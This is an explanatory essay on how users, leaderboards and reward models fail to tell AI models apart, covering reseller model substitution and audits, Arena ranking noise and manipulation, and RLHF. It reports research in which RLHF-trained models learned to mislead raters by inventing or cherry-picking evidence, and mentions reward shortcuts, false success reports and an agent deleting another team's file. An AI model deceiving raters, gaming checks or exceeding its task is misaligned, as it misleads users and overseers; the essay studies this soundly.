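Many businesses buy access to AI models from a reseller or gateway, which passes their requests on to a model. The customer sees only text, so a dishonest reseller can charge for an expensive model and use a cheap one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call this substitution when it affects every request and dilution when it affects only some. They cite a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the services failed an identity check. One service sold as GPT-5 had the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Not every failure is fraud, because a reseller can also misconfigure its system. The survey doesn't show how many customers had become suspicious.

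Zhang and colleagues' audit, IRIS, prompts a service for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at making up random numbers, and each model produces different ones too often. The auditor first collects answers from the genuine model and from likely substitutes, then checks the service's answers for the substitutes' patterns.

In an invented example, the genuine model picks 7 in 80% of its "random" digits and the substitute picks it in 30%. If the reseller sends 30% of requests to the substitute, 7 will appear in

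0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

of answers. About 50 requests are enough to detect the drop from 80% to 65% with 80% power. The auditor can also work backwards from the 65% to estimate the diluted share. Now suppose a user tries to detect the same dilution from correctness, where the genuine model is right 90% of the time and the substitute 80%. The overall rate falls only to 87%, so she would have to check about 670 answers, even if she knew the original rate exactly.

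In tests on pairs of commercial models that its probes could separate well, IRIS detected 30% dilution in 85% of cases, with false alarms in 1.7%. It estimated the diluted share to within 4 percentage points when it had examples from the substitute. Zhang and colleagues also compared companies that offered the same open model, and IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of real differences in compression and low-level software. An alarm alone therefore doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model, since two honest sellers of the same model may provide slightly different products.

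A reseller can make detection harder by starting the conversation with the genuine model. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied conversations in which a cheaper model took over after four of eight exchanges. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with every message, so the later exchanges cost the most, and the switch saved 52% to 61% of the bill. The cheaper model also imitated the style of the earlier answers. A classifier that had identified DeepSeek's model as a substitute in 97% of cases caught it in only 72% when it took over from Claude Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. The effect depended on which model was being imitated, and the classifier still caught 92% of DeepSeek's replies in conversations begun by GPT-6.1 Sol.

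To find the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier answers in the style of a third model, and the substitute's replies moved towards that style. These results are for classifiers, but they should worry users too, because a sudden change of style is probably the easiest sign of a swap to notice, and much of that change disappears when the substitute imitates the earlier answers.

Requests for random numbers still exposed every substitute, but they also raised false alarms, because a long conversation changes which numbers the genuine model picks. Google's Gemma 27B chose 3 for 94% of its random digits in new conversations and 7 for 77% of them in long ones. An auditor who compared long conversations with new ones would have mistaken genuine Claude Sonnet for a substitute 28% of the time. Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the official model several times and checking whether the reseller's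 reply stands out from the official ones. Four such checks caught 81% of substitutes with a 5.6% false alarm rate, and cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

Most users will never run such a test, and they can't rely on asking the model its name. DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and a reseller can instruct any substitute to give the advertised name. Users do sometimes catch a swap. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a programmer describes how Codex suddenly became much slower one afternoon and had a "very different feeling". According to the program's log, the older GPT-5.2 was answering. The programmer noticed partly because of the speed, and might have missed a substitute that answered just as quickly.

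### From GPT-4o to GPT-5 and back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning and introduced a router, a program that decides which of several models answers each message. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how users soon filled a Reddit forum with complaints. Some had lost a tool they depended on for work, and others missed something closer to a companion. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

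OpenAI had made several changes at once, and one of them, the router that picked a model for each message, had failed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the day after launch that the router had been broken for much of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even a working router could give the same person a strong model for one message and a weak one for the next. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that it was often unclear whether people were judging GPT-5, the router or the version that reasons before it answers. Usage limits also changed within days. A complaint that "GPT-5 is worse" could therefore refer to a fault, a deliberate change, or a model the user hadn't meant to choose.

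Many complaints were about GPT-5's manner. Reddit users quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* called it "sterile" and said it answered "briefly and dryly". Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had underestimated how much some people valued GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". Preferences were nearly even in the blind comparisons of the two models, so the complaints didn't reflect a general preference for GPT-4o. But they weren't mistaken. Someone who used GPT-4o for conversation could correctly report that the product had become worse for them while improving at code. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* objects to critics who dismissed unhappy users as lonely or unserious and who equated progress with skill at programming.

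OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* reports that the restored model's answers still seemed closer to GPT-5's. When the author asked the model why, it replied that OpenAI could alter its behaviour without changing the underlying model. That is possible, but a model has no special access to such facts about its own deployment, so the reply adds no evidence. The author had tested it only briefly and knew about the switch. A few days of using GPT-5, or the suspicion that OpenAI had cheated, could have made the same answers feel different.

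### What a provider can learn from complaints

When a product has many users, a change that almost none of them mind can still draw a large number of complaints. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out, and if one in 10,000 had posted a complaint, there would have been 70,000 posts. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it every day, but Fortune (2026) estimates that this could be 100,000 people.

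A sudden surge is more informative than a high total, but it often has an innocent cause. Suppose that serious faults occur in 5% of weeks, and that complaints surge in 60% of those weeks and 10% of all others. After a surge, the chance of a fault is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

A surge in reports raises the probability of a fault from 5% to nearly 25%, which is enough to justify an investigation, although three surges out of four would still be false alarms. A quiet week lowers the probability to about 2%, so a fault is still possible, especially one with no visible symptoms. These rates are invented, and a company could estimate its own only if it had an independent way to find faults that nobody reported.

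The details of complaints are more useful for finding a fault than the number of complaints. "Claude got dumber" could have almost any cause, including a change in the user, but an answer that switches to Korean mid-sentence gives an engineer something to look for. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI changed its feedback tool so that it could trace a report to the exact conversation and the machine that produced it. A company can use this kind of tracing to connect scattered complaints to a fault that affects only a few servers.

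A provider, unlike its users, can also bring back the old version for a blind comparison. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people separately which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable. If people choose the old and new versions equally often but accept fewer answers from both than they did a year ago, their standards have probably risen. If they consistently choose the old version, they have noticed a real difference, and the provider still has to find out whether they prefer its accuracy or its manner.

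## What weak discrimination does to leaderboards and preference training

A leaderboard adds up votes from people who noticed that one answer was more accurate, people who liked one model's manner, and people who noticed nothing and picked an answer anyway. With enough votes, the guesses cancel out, but a taste that many voters share does not. The same is true when developers train models on people's preferences, and training can also spread the shared taste to new answers.

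### When most voters guess

Imagine that a share q of voters can see a difference between two models, and that they pick the better model with probability w. Even for these voters w is below 1, because the better model sometimes gives the worse answer. Everyone else flips a coin. The better model's share of decisive votes is then

win rate = qw + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 + q(w − 0.5)

If w is 0.8, the better model would win 80% of votes if everyone could see the difference, and would lead by 241 points on Arena's scale. If only a quarter of voters can see it, the better model wins 57.5% and leads by 53 points. The order is still right, but the gap is less than a quarter as large.

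| Voters who see the difference | Better model's win rate | Lead in points | Votes for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 241 | about 20 |
| 50% | 65% | 108 | about 85 |
| 25% | 57.5% | 53 | about 350 |
| 10% | 53% | 21 | about 2,200 |

As with limited attention, halving the share of discerning voters roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

Models with similar scores may therefore differ more than their scores suggest. Suppose only a quarter of Arena's voters can see differences between models, and the rest choose at random. The 34-point gap between first and 15th place in November 2026 would then mean that the voters who can see differences prefer the leader about 70% of the time. If everyone voted as they do, the gap would be about 140 points.

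Enough votes can make up for a lot of guessing. A real 10-point lead would reach significance only about half the time with 4,600 decisive votes, and 80% of the time with about 9,500. Arena has votes on this scale, but the top two models were still too close to separate in the September 2026 ranking reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). They had 27,189 and 72,099 votes, and scores of 1507 ± 5 and 1505 ± 4. By late November, according to IT之家, only two points separated 7th place from 10th, and a direct comparison would need about 240,000 votes to detect a gap that small.

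Votes on greetings provide some direct evidence of guessing. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 and found over 1,000 in which the prompt was only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies often barely differed, yet voters chose a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across all prompts. Jung and colleagues consider these choices arbitrary. Some voters may have preferred the warmer greeting, but that isn't evidence of a stronger model either. Greetings made up less than 1% of the votes, so we can't infer from them how common guessing is on real questions.

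### When the others share a taste

The coin-flippers do little harm because their votes split evenly. Now suppose that the 75% who can't see which model is better like the weaker one's formatting, and vote for it 65 to 35. The better model's win rate is

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 46%

The weaker model now leads by 26 points. The better model still has about a 20% chance of being ahead after 100 votes, but that chance falls below 1% after 1,000 votes and is practically zero after 10,000. With 100,000 votes, a confidence interval would put the weaker model's lead between 24 and 28 points. The interval would be correct about what voters prefer, because it measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes.

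For the better model to win, the discerning voters' margin has to outweigh everyone else's:

q(w − 0.5) > (1 − q)b

where b is the margin by which the others favour the weaker model. In this example b is 0.15, so the better model leads only if more than a third of voters can see that it is better. Arena has collected more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards, but with fewer than a third of voters in that position, 82 million votes would give the wrong order.

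Voters can also disagree without anyone guessing or making a mistake. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, report that 72% of the decisive votes in an Arena dataset cancel out because each has an opposing vote on the same two models. That much cancellation can still leave one model well ahead. If a model wins 64 votes out of 100, its 36 losses offset 36 of its wins, so 72 votes cancel out.

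Moondra and colleagues' comparison of languages is more informative. When they fitted a separate ranking for each language, the models' scores were much further apart than in the global ranking or in rankings based on random groups of votes. Speakers of different languages therefore seem to prefer different models. The size of the effect is doubtful because some of the rankings are based on as few as 50 votes, and a model that happens to win its only two votes in such a group can get an extreme score.

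### Two votes that changed the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could delete from an Arena dataset to change the model in first place. They couldn't try every combination of 57,477 votes, so they estimated how strongly each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, deleted the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores. Deleting two votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, above GPT-4-0125-preview.

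In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have the most influence because the Bradley-Terry method adjusts scores in proportion to how unexpected each result is. A model with a 400-point lead should win 91% of the time, so one loss lowers its score ten times as much as one win raises it. A voter who picks at random in a match with a strong favourite will cause an upset half the time.

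The finding mainly shows that the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were practically tied. The same method found that deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games would change the top-ranked team, even though basketball games aren't decided by votes. Huang and colleagues also searched for the most damaging votes to remove, and random deletions would hardly ever remove those votes together. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that up to 30 random changes to the votes barely moved the ranking. Even with targeted changes, putting one model above another by more than the margin of error took 13 times as many changes, on average, as merely reversing their order.

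The ranking on MT-bench, an older test, was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of its 3,355 human judgments, or 2.7%, to change the top model. They suggest that this is because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. However, MT-bench compared only six models, which probably left larger gaps between adjacent ranks, so the use of experts may be only part of the reason.

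Arena publishes confidence intervals as its main safeguard against reading too much into small gaps. It also gives each model a rank spread, the range of places it could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If two models' spreads overlap, Arena counts them as tied. This method is cautious, since scores of 1507 ± 5 and 1499 ± 4 have overlapping intervals even though an 8-point gap between those two models would normally be statistically significant.

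Showing the uncertainty in a ranking can warn readers about chance effects, if they look at the spread and not only at the order of the list. It doesn't protect the ranking from targeted changes. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where one model held first place alone, even after allowing for uncertainty, but lost it when they deleted a small fraction of the votes.

### Testing many versions and releasing one

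A company can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and then decide which to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 such models from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard. Cohere began the study because it thought Arena was showing one of its models to too few voters.

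A company that tests many versions of a model and picks the highest score gains an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose it tests 27 identical models, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, or a margin of about ±20. The best of 27 draws from a bell curve lies about two standard deviations above the average, so the luckiest copy should score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between.

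Arena replied that the two scores have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose between scores benefits from noise. The more serious dispute is over the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports that figure, since 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal models should then score about 14 points too high.

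This luck fades when new people vote on the released model, but a gain from real differences between versions lasts, and it may have little to do with strength. In an invented example, 27 versions vary in strength with a standard deviation of 10 points and, independently, in how much voters like their style with a standard deviation of 20. The standard deviation of the total is √(10² + 20²), about 22 points, so the top-scoring version should score about 45 points above average. Only 9 of those points come from strength, and the other 36 from style.

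Arena argued that everyone benefits when testing helps companies find their best models. In this example, the chosen version would be slightly stronger than average, but that would account for only a fifth of its lead. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that Arena's first replies had avoided the issue of choosing the best score. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions a company had tested and how each had scored.

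Arena has dealt with the effect of luck on scores, but not with companies' selection of the best-scoring version. Since September 2025, it has labelled scores based on votes from before a model's release "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test multiple versions, and Arena tells only the company how an unreleased model scored. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and allowing perhaps three versions at a time. New votes can't remove an increase in score that comes from style, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones.

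Singh and colleagues also criticised how unevenly Arena showed different companies' models. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while Reka, a small company, never had a model in more than 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Arena reweights the votes, which can correct the average, but rarely shown models still have less certain scores because they get fewer votes. Their makers also see fewer of the prompts people type into Arena, which matters for training.

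### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models, citing a high Arena score. The score belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different model from the one Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top". The released model lacked this tuning and ranked lower.

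Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and added the released model to the leaderboard. It also now requires any company that puts a model on the leaderboard before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the company releases a different model, Arena removes the score until it has tested the new one.

This should prevent another mismatch between the tested and released models. But a company can still tune a model to please Arena's voters and release that same model. Meta's two versions show that a company can change a model's rank considerably by optimising it for voters. They don't show how much of the gain came from style, since a model tuned for human preference may also follow instructions better.

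### Rigged votes

Deliberate rigging can distort a leaderboard, as can honest votes based on guesswork or formatting. Someone who wants to promote a particular model can vote for it whenever it appears. Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this, because software can often recognise a model's style. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

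A crowded leaderboard makes this easier. If a model has won half of its 30,000 votes against equally strong opponents, 300 additional wins raise its score by about 3 points. In November 2026, that would have moved a model from 10th place to 7th.

In September 2025 Arena introduced a filter that discards votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It should catch anyone who always picks the left-hand answer or always supports one company. It will have more trouble with an attacker who spreads the votes over many accounts and votes normally most of the time, and it can't find a pattern in a single vote from a one-time visitor. Researchers have also proposed requiring people to log in and limiting how often they can vote. Both would make an attack more expensive but would probably also deter some honest visitors.

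Arena also removes excess copies of very common prompts, which cuts about 10% of votes. Jung and colleagues found 205 votes on how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a popular trick question. Because Arena matches identical prompts, slightly reworded copies may remain.

### Correcting for style

In 2024, Arena's researchers tried to separate what a model says from how it says it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, called style control. They added four measures to the Bradley-Terry formula: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. In simplified form,

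log-odds that A beats B = (A's score − B's score) + γ × (style difference)

The computer estimates γ, the influence of style on votes, together with the scores. For length, the style difference is (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two answers. The difference is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words.

The earlier example with the 65–35 voters shows how style control can restore the right order. Suppose the weaker model uses its attractive formatting in only half of its answers. When it does, the better model wins 46% of votes. When it doesn't, the other voters guess at random and the better model wins 57.5%. Comparing the two results shows that the formatting is worth about 79 points. Without that effect, the better model leads by 53 points rather than 241, because style control can correct for a shared taste but can't help guessers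 tell the models apart.

On the real leaderboard, two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest influence. These shifts fit what many users had suspected, but that doesn't prove the new order is more accurate.

Arena later added emoji and tone to its controls, using another language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, about as often as the large Llama 3 beat the small one. When Arena controlled for these features, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 fell in the rankings, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. At least part of the rank of Meta's tuned Llama 4 had therefore come from features that Arena could measure.

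Style control can correct too much or too little. Long answers may win because voters like length or because a fuller explanation is better, and researchers can't tell from the votes which reason applies. If length usually comes with quality, style control removes credit that a model has earned. It corrects too little when voters are influenced by a style that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone. Style effects also vary between tasks, and in August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default to its web search leaderboard after finding different effects there. Li and colleagues wanted to run randomised experiments, which would settle much of this. Researchers could show some voters a plain version of an answer and others a formatted version with the same words.

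### Harder prompts have a price

Arena's expert prompts, which clearly separated Claude Opus 4.5 from Grok 4.1, should reduce guessing by raising the share of voters who can see a difference. But they make up only 5.5% of all prompts. The number of votes needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a gap must be about 4.3 times as large on expert prompts as on all prompts to be equally clear. The gap between Opus and Grok easily met this threshold, but for most other models the full leaderboard may be more precise.

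Arena's older "hard" category contains about a third of all prompts, so the gap between two models needs to be only 1.7 times as large as it would with the full set. Expert prompts also change what the ranking measures. A lead on difficult physics questions is weak evidence of which model is better at writing a birthday invitation, though it may be better evidence of which is stronger.

### How preferences become a training goal

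Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models using reward models based on millions of its users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts with a number, called a reward, how much people will like the answer. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The developer first collects pairs of answers and asks people which one they prefer. The reward model then learns from these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

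P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to give a higher probability to the choice the person made. A leaderboard gives each model one score, but a reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it must learn which features of an answer people tend to like.

In the next stage, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Nobody needs to read the new answers, so any mistake in the reward model can affect millions of them.

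### Random errors cost data and shared errors become goals

When some raters guess at random, the reward model learns more slowly to score correct answers above wrong ones. Suppose a quarter of raters notice that an answer is correct and choose it 80% of the time. If all raters did this, a correct answer would score 1.39 higher than a wrong one. Because the rest choose at random, the difference is only 0.30. The chatbot still learns to prefer correct answers, but the developer needs about 18 times as many ratings to establish that difference as it would if every rater were attentive.

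Even random errors do some harm when they are more common on some questions than on others. Nearly every rater can see whether a poem rhymes, but few will notice a wrong drug dose, so preference training will reward rhyming much more than correct doses. If a chatbot can't improve at everything at once, its rhymes may improve first.

A taste that voters share does more damage. With the same invented voters, attractive formatting is worth 0.45 in reward, or 79 points on Arena's scale.

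| Answer | Reward for being correct | Reward for formatting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong and well formatted | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Correct and well formatted | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The highest-rated answers are both correct and well formatted, so training still rewards the chatbot for being correct when it can. But formatting every answer well is easier to learn than answering every question correctly. When the chatbot doesn't know the answer, a well-formatted guess gets a higher reward than any plain response. If raters also like confidence, the guess will sound confident.

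A biased leaderboard puts existing models in the wrong order, and a careful reader can ignore it. But training on the same votes produces a model with more of whatever the raters liked, including features that make its mistakes harder to notice. Collecting more ratings gives a more precise estimate of how much raters favor formatting, but doesn't reduce the reward for it.

### Models that became more convincing

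Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used standard RLHF to train small models to write programs and to answer questions about long texts. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known solutions.

After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models hadn't become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. In the reading task, the model had learned to defend wrong answers by inventing evidence or choosing it selectively. It learned this without being told to deceive anyone, because answers that convinced the raters earned higher rewards whether or not they were right.

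The experiment used models that are weak by today's standards and raters who were short of time, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in current products. It is still strong evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers knew which answers were correct and could tell whether answers had become better or only more convincing.

Later evidence from larger systems supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Arena. With none, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts judged by an AI. When 70% of the training examples came from Arena, it won 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and no human judges, so the result may not carry over to its leaderboard. Still, the difference between the gains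 on ArenaHard and on other tasks suggests that the model learned what this kind of judge rates highly more than it improved in general ability.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows that the problem can reach a major product, although OpenAI had also used training signals other than users' ratings. That update and Meta's tuned Llama 4 show that optimising for approval can raise approval a good deal without a matching gain in ability. They don't show that it usually makes models less accurate. Raters also reward correct answers, so the net effect on accuracy depends on how often they notice errors.

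### Experts, automatic checks and assistance

Developers can hire experts to try to raise the share of raters who notice errors. If three-quarters of experts see the difference between two answers and only a quarter of ordinary users do, the better answer wins 72.5% of the experts' votes and 57.5% of the users'. The experts' margin over an even split is three times as large, so one expert rating is worth about nine ordinary ones, and hiring experts would save money even if each rating cost five times as much.

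The advantage is even greater when the other raters share a taste. If the remaining quarter of the experts still favour attractive formatting 65 to 35, the better answer wins 69% of the experts' votes. It lost among ordinary users, and collecting more of their ratings could not have reversed that result.

These figures are invented, and the real advantage varies. When graduate students re-judged Arena's votes on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, one of their careful judgments was worth perhaps one and a half to two of the voters'. Experts have an advantage only in their own field, and they help most where ordinary users notice almost nothing, as with the flawed medical answers that ordinary readers trusted.

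For tasks with checkable answers, a developer can replace raters with an automatic test and base the reward on whether the answer passes. Raters' taste for formatting and charm then no longer affects the reward, but training depends heavily on the quality of the test. If the test omits a requirement, a model can earn full reward without meeting it, and training will reinforce any shortcut that passes. Automatic tests can therefore have systematic errors, just as raters can. They also can't be used to measure whether a condolence letter is tactful or whether advice about a quarrel is wise, and ordinary users often ask for such things.

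Assisted evaluation keeps the human rater but makes errors easier to notice, for example by providing a button that runs the code, a list of sources or a second model that checks for mistakes. In the running example, if this help raised the share of discerning raters from 25% to 50%, the better answer's win rate would rise from 46% to 57.5%, putting it ahead.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about a text they couldn't read, while two models that could read it argued for opposite answers. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Each model could strengthen its case by exposing the other's mistakes, an incentive that is missing when a single persuasive model argues alone. But the judges chose between two given answers, one of which was always right, and real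 questions seldom come in that form.

Assistance can also spread errors. An assisting model trained on the same ratings as the chatbot may share its faults, and a rater who trusts it will approve answers she would otherwise have doubted. The assisting model should therefore give the rater evidence she can check, such as a failed test or a quotation from the source, as well as a verdict.

A developer can test any of these methods by including pairs with a known right answer among those being rated. In some of these pairs, the wrong answer should be longer, friendlier and better formatted. If raters choose the wrong answer in these pairs more than half the time, the developer should stop buying ratings of that kind, because more of them will further train the model to favor presentation over correctness.

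## What weak discrimination means for the market

A developer who pays experts to catch errors has to recover the cost from customers, most of whom would never have noticed the errors. Economists have studied this kind of problem since 1970, mostly in markets such as used cars and repairs.

### Qualities that buyers can and can't judge

The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. A shopper can see the colour of a coat but has to open a tin of tuna to learn how it tastes. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge reliably even after using them. After a repair, a car owner knows the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part.

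A chatbot has search, experience and credence qualities. A buyer can look up its price and usage limits in advance, and a few days of use will show whether she likes its tone. Whether she can judge its accuracy depends on the question and on her expertise. A cook can test a recipe by making it, but a patient who asks about a rash may recover for reasons unrelated to the answer. The flawed medical answers in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues were credence goods for the ordinary people who trusted them, but not for the physicians who read them.

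Runnable code is closer to an experience good, because users can see when a program crashes. But a program can run without errors and still store passwords insecurely, so its security is a credence quality for most buyers.

Safety is mostly a credence quality too, since users rarely notice failures such as a false report of success. Some of the harm falls on other people. The agent that deleted another team's file gave its user the free space he had asked for, and even a user who noticed the deletion might not pay much for a model that doesn't delete other people's files.

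George Akerlof showed in 1970 what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half the chatbots on sale are worth $30 a month to a buyer and half are worth $10, and buyers can't tell which is which. A buyer who doesn't mind risk will pay at most $20 for either. If a good chatbot costs $22 a month to provide, its maker loses money on every customer and withdraws it. Buyers then realise that only the bad ones are left and pay at most $10. Nobody sells the good chatbots, even though they are worth $8 a month more to buyers than they cost to provide.

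Weak AI models are unlikely to drive good ones out of the market, as Akerlof argued bad used cars could. Unlike someone selling a used car, AI companies want their customers to come back next month, and they offer free trials. Akerlof also described how guarantees, brand names and licences can counteract the problem. A more realistic danger is that companies keep selling good models but invest too little in whatever buyers can't judge.

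### An improvement that is worth making and does not pay

In an invented example, a company has ten million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. It could spend $300 million to make its model's answers more accurate for the year before the next model replaces it. Subscribers would each value the extra accuracy at $3 a month if they knew about it, or $360 million in total over the year. The improvement is therefore worth $60 million more than it costs.

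But only one subscriber in ten can tell whether a chatbot has the improvement, and only half of those would switch to a rival to get it. By making the improvement, the company keeps 500,000 subscribers it would otherwise lose. They pay $120 million a year, so the company is $180 million worse off than if it had done nothing. Charging everyone $3 more wouldn't help, because nine subscribers in ten would notice only the higher price. To break even, the company needs 1.25 million subscribers, or one in eight, who notice the improvement and would leave without it.

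Suppose the company instead spends $100 million on a warmer tone, which subscribers value at 50 cents a month on average. The change is worth $60 million to them in total, less than it costs. But everyone notices tone, and if one subscriber in twenty likes the change enough to switch for it, the company again protects $120 million in revenue and makes a profit of $20 million. Its income depends on how many people would switch for a change, and more may switch for a trivial change than for a valuable one.

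A real company might also expect the accuracy improvement to help its reputation in later years, which would make the improvement more attractive. How well the example applies to real markets depends mainly on how strongly buyers respond to capability.

### What software developers choose

The best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company and can switch between them by changing one line of code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) matches weekly usage and prices of 358 model versions with their benchmark results, up to October 2026. A version that starts out near the frontier typically loses half of its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and about 96% within a year, even though the model stays the same and its price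 rarely changes. Newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of the lost share.

These buyers favour stronger models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another has about 15 times its share of use, with price, speed and several other features held constant.

| Use | Effect of one standard deviation more capability on a model's share | Weeks until a leading version loses half its share |
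|---|---|---|
| Programming | 21 times | 9 |
| Science | 5.6 times | 15 |
| Health | 4.9 times | 38 |
| Legal | 4.5 times | 22 |
| Trivia | 1.7 times | 37 |

The effects in the middle column are for April 2024 to May 2025, and each could be too high or too low by a factor of about two and a half. For trivia, the data are compatible with no effect. The estimates are lower over the whole period to October 2026, partly because OpenRouter later published less complete figures, but the effect is still largest for programming (about 7 times) and smallest for trivia (about 1).

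We would expect roughly this order if buyers respond to quality they can observe. Programmers can run the code. Accuracy surely matters in health and law, but it is harder to check, and buyers there respond to capability much less. Trivia has a simpler explanation, since a cheap model may answer most of the questions just as well. But the programmers may not have noticed the differences themselves. Benchmark results are public, and buyers who simply chose the highest-scoring model would produce much the same pattern.

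The same buyers look less discerning when price is taken into account. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark performance. Yet open-weight models made up only about 25% of use on OpenRouter in December 2025, down from a peak of 45% in August. The benchmarks may miss something that matters to buyers. Buyers may also value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or a lack of customer support.

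Buyers don't always want the strongest model. In late 2025, the models people used for programming averaged 0.51 on the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues used, and the models people used for translation averaged 0.32. The best model available scored over 0.7. For many jobs, the extra capability apparently wasn't worth the extra money.

Many firms are also in a poor position to compare models because they use only one. By mid-2025 about half used several in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of these still gave more than 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think such firms are trying out alternatives. This is consistent with Fradkin's earlier *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which found that use of a new model rises quickly and then settles within weeks. When Anthropic released new versions of its Sonnet model, most of their use came from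 customers switching from older Sonnets, and hardly any came from customers leaving other companies' models. The customers who stayed with Sonnet may have tested the alternatives and found it better for their work, or they may have upgraded out of habit.

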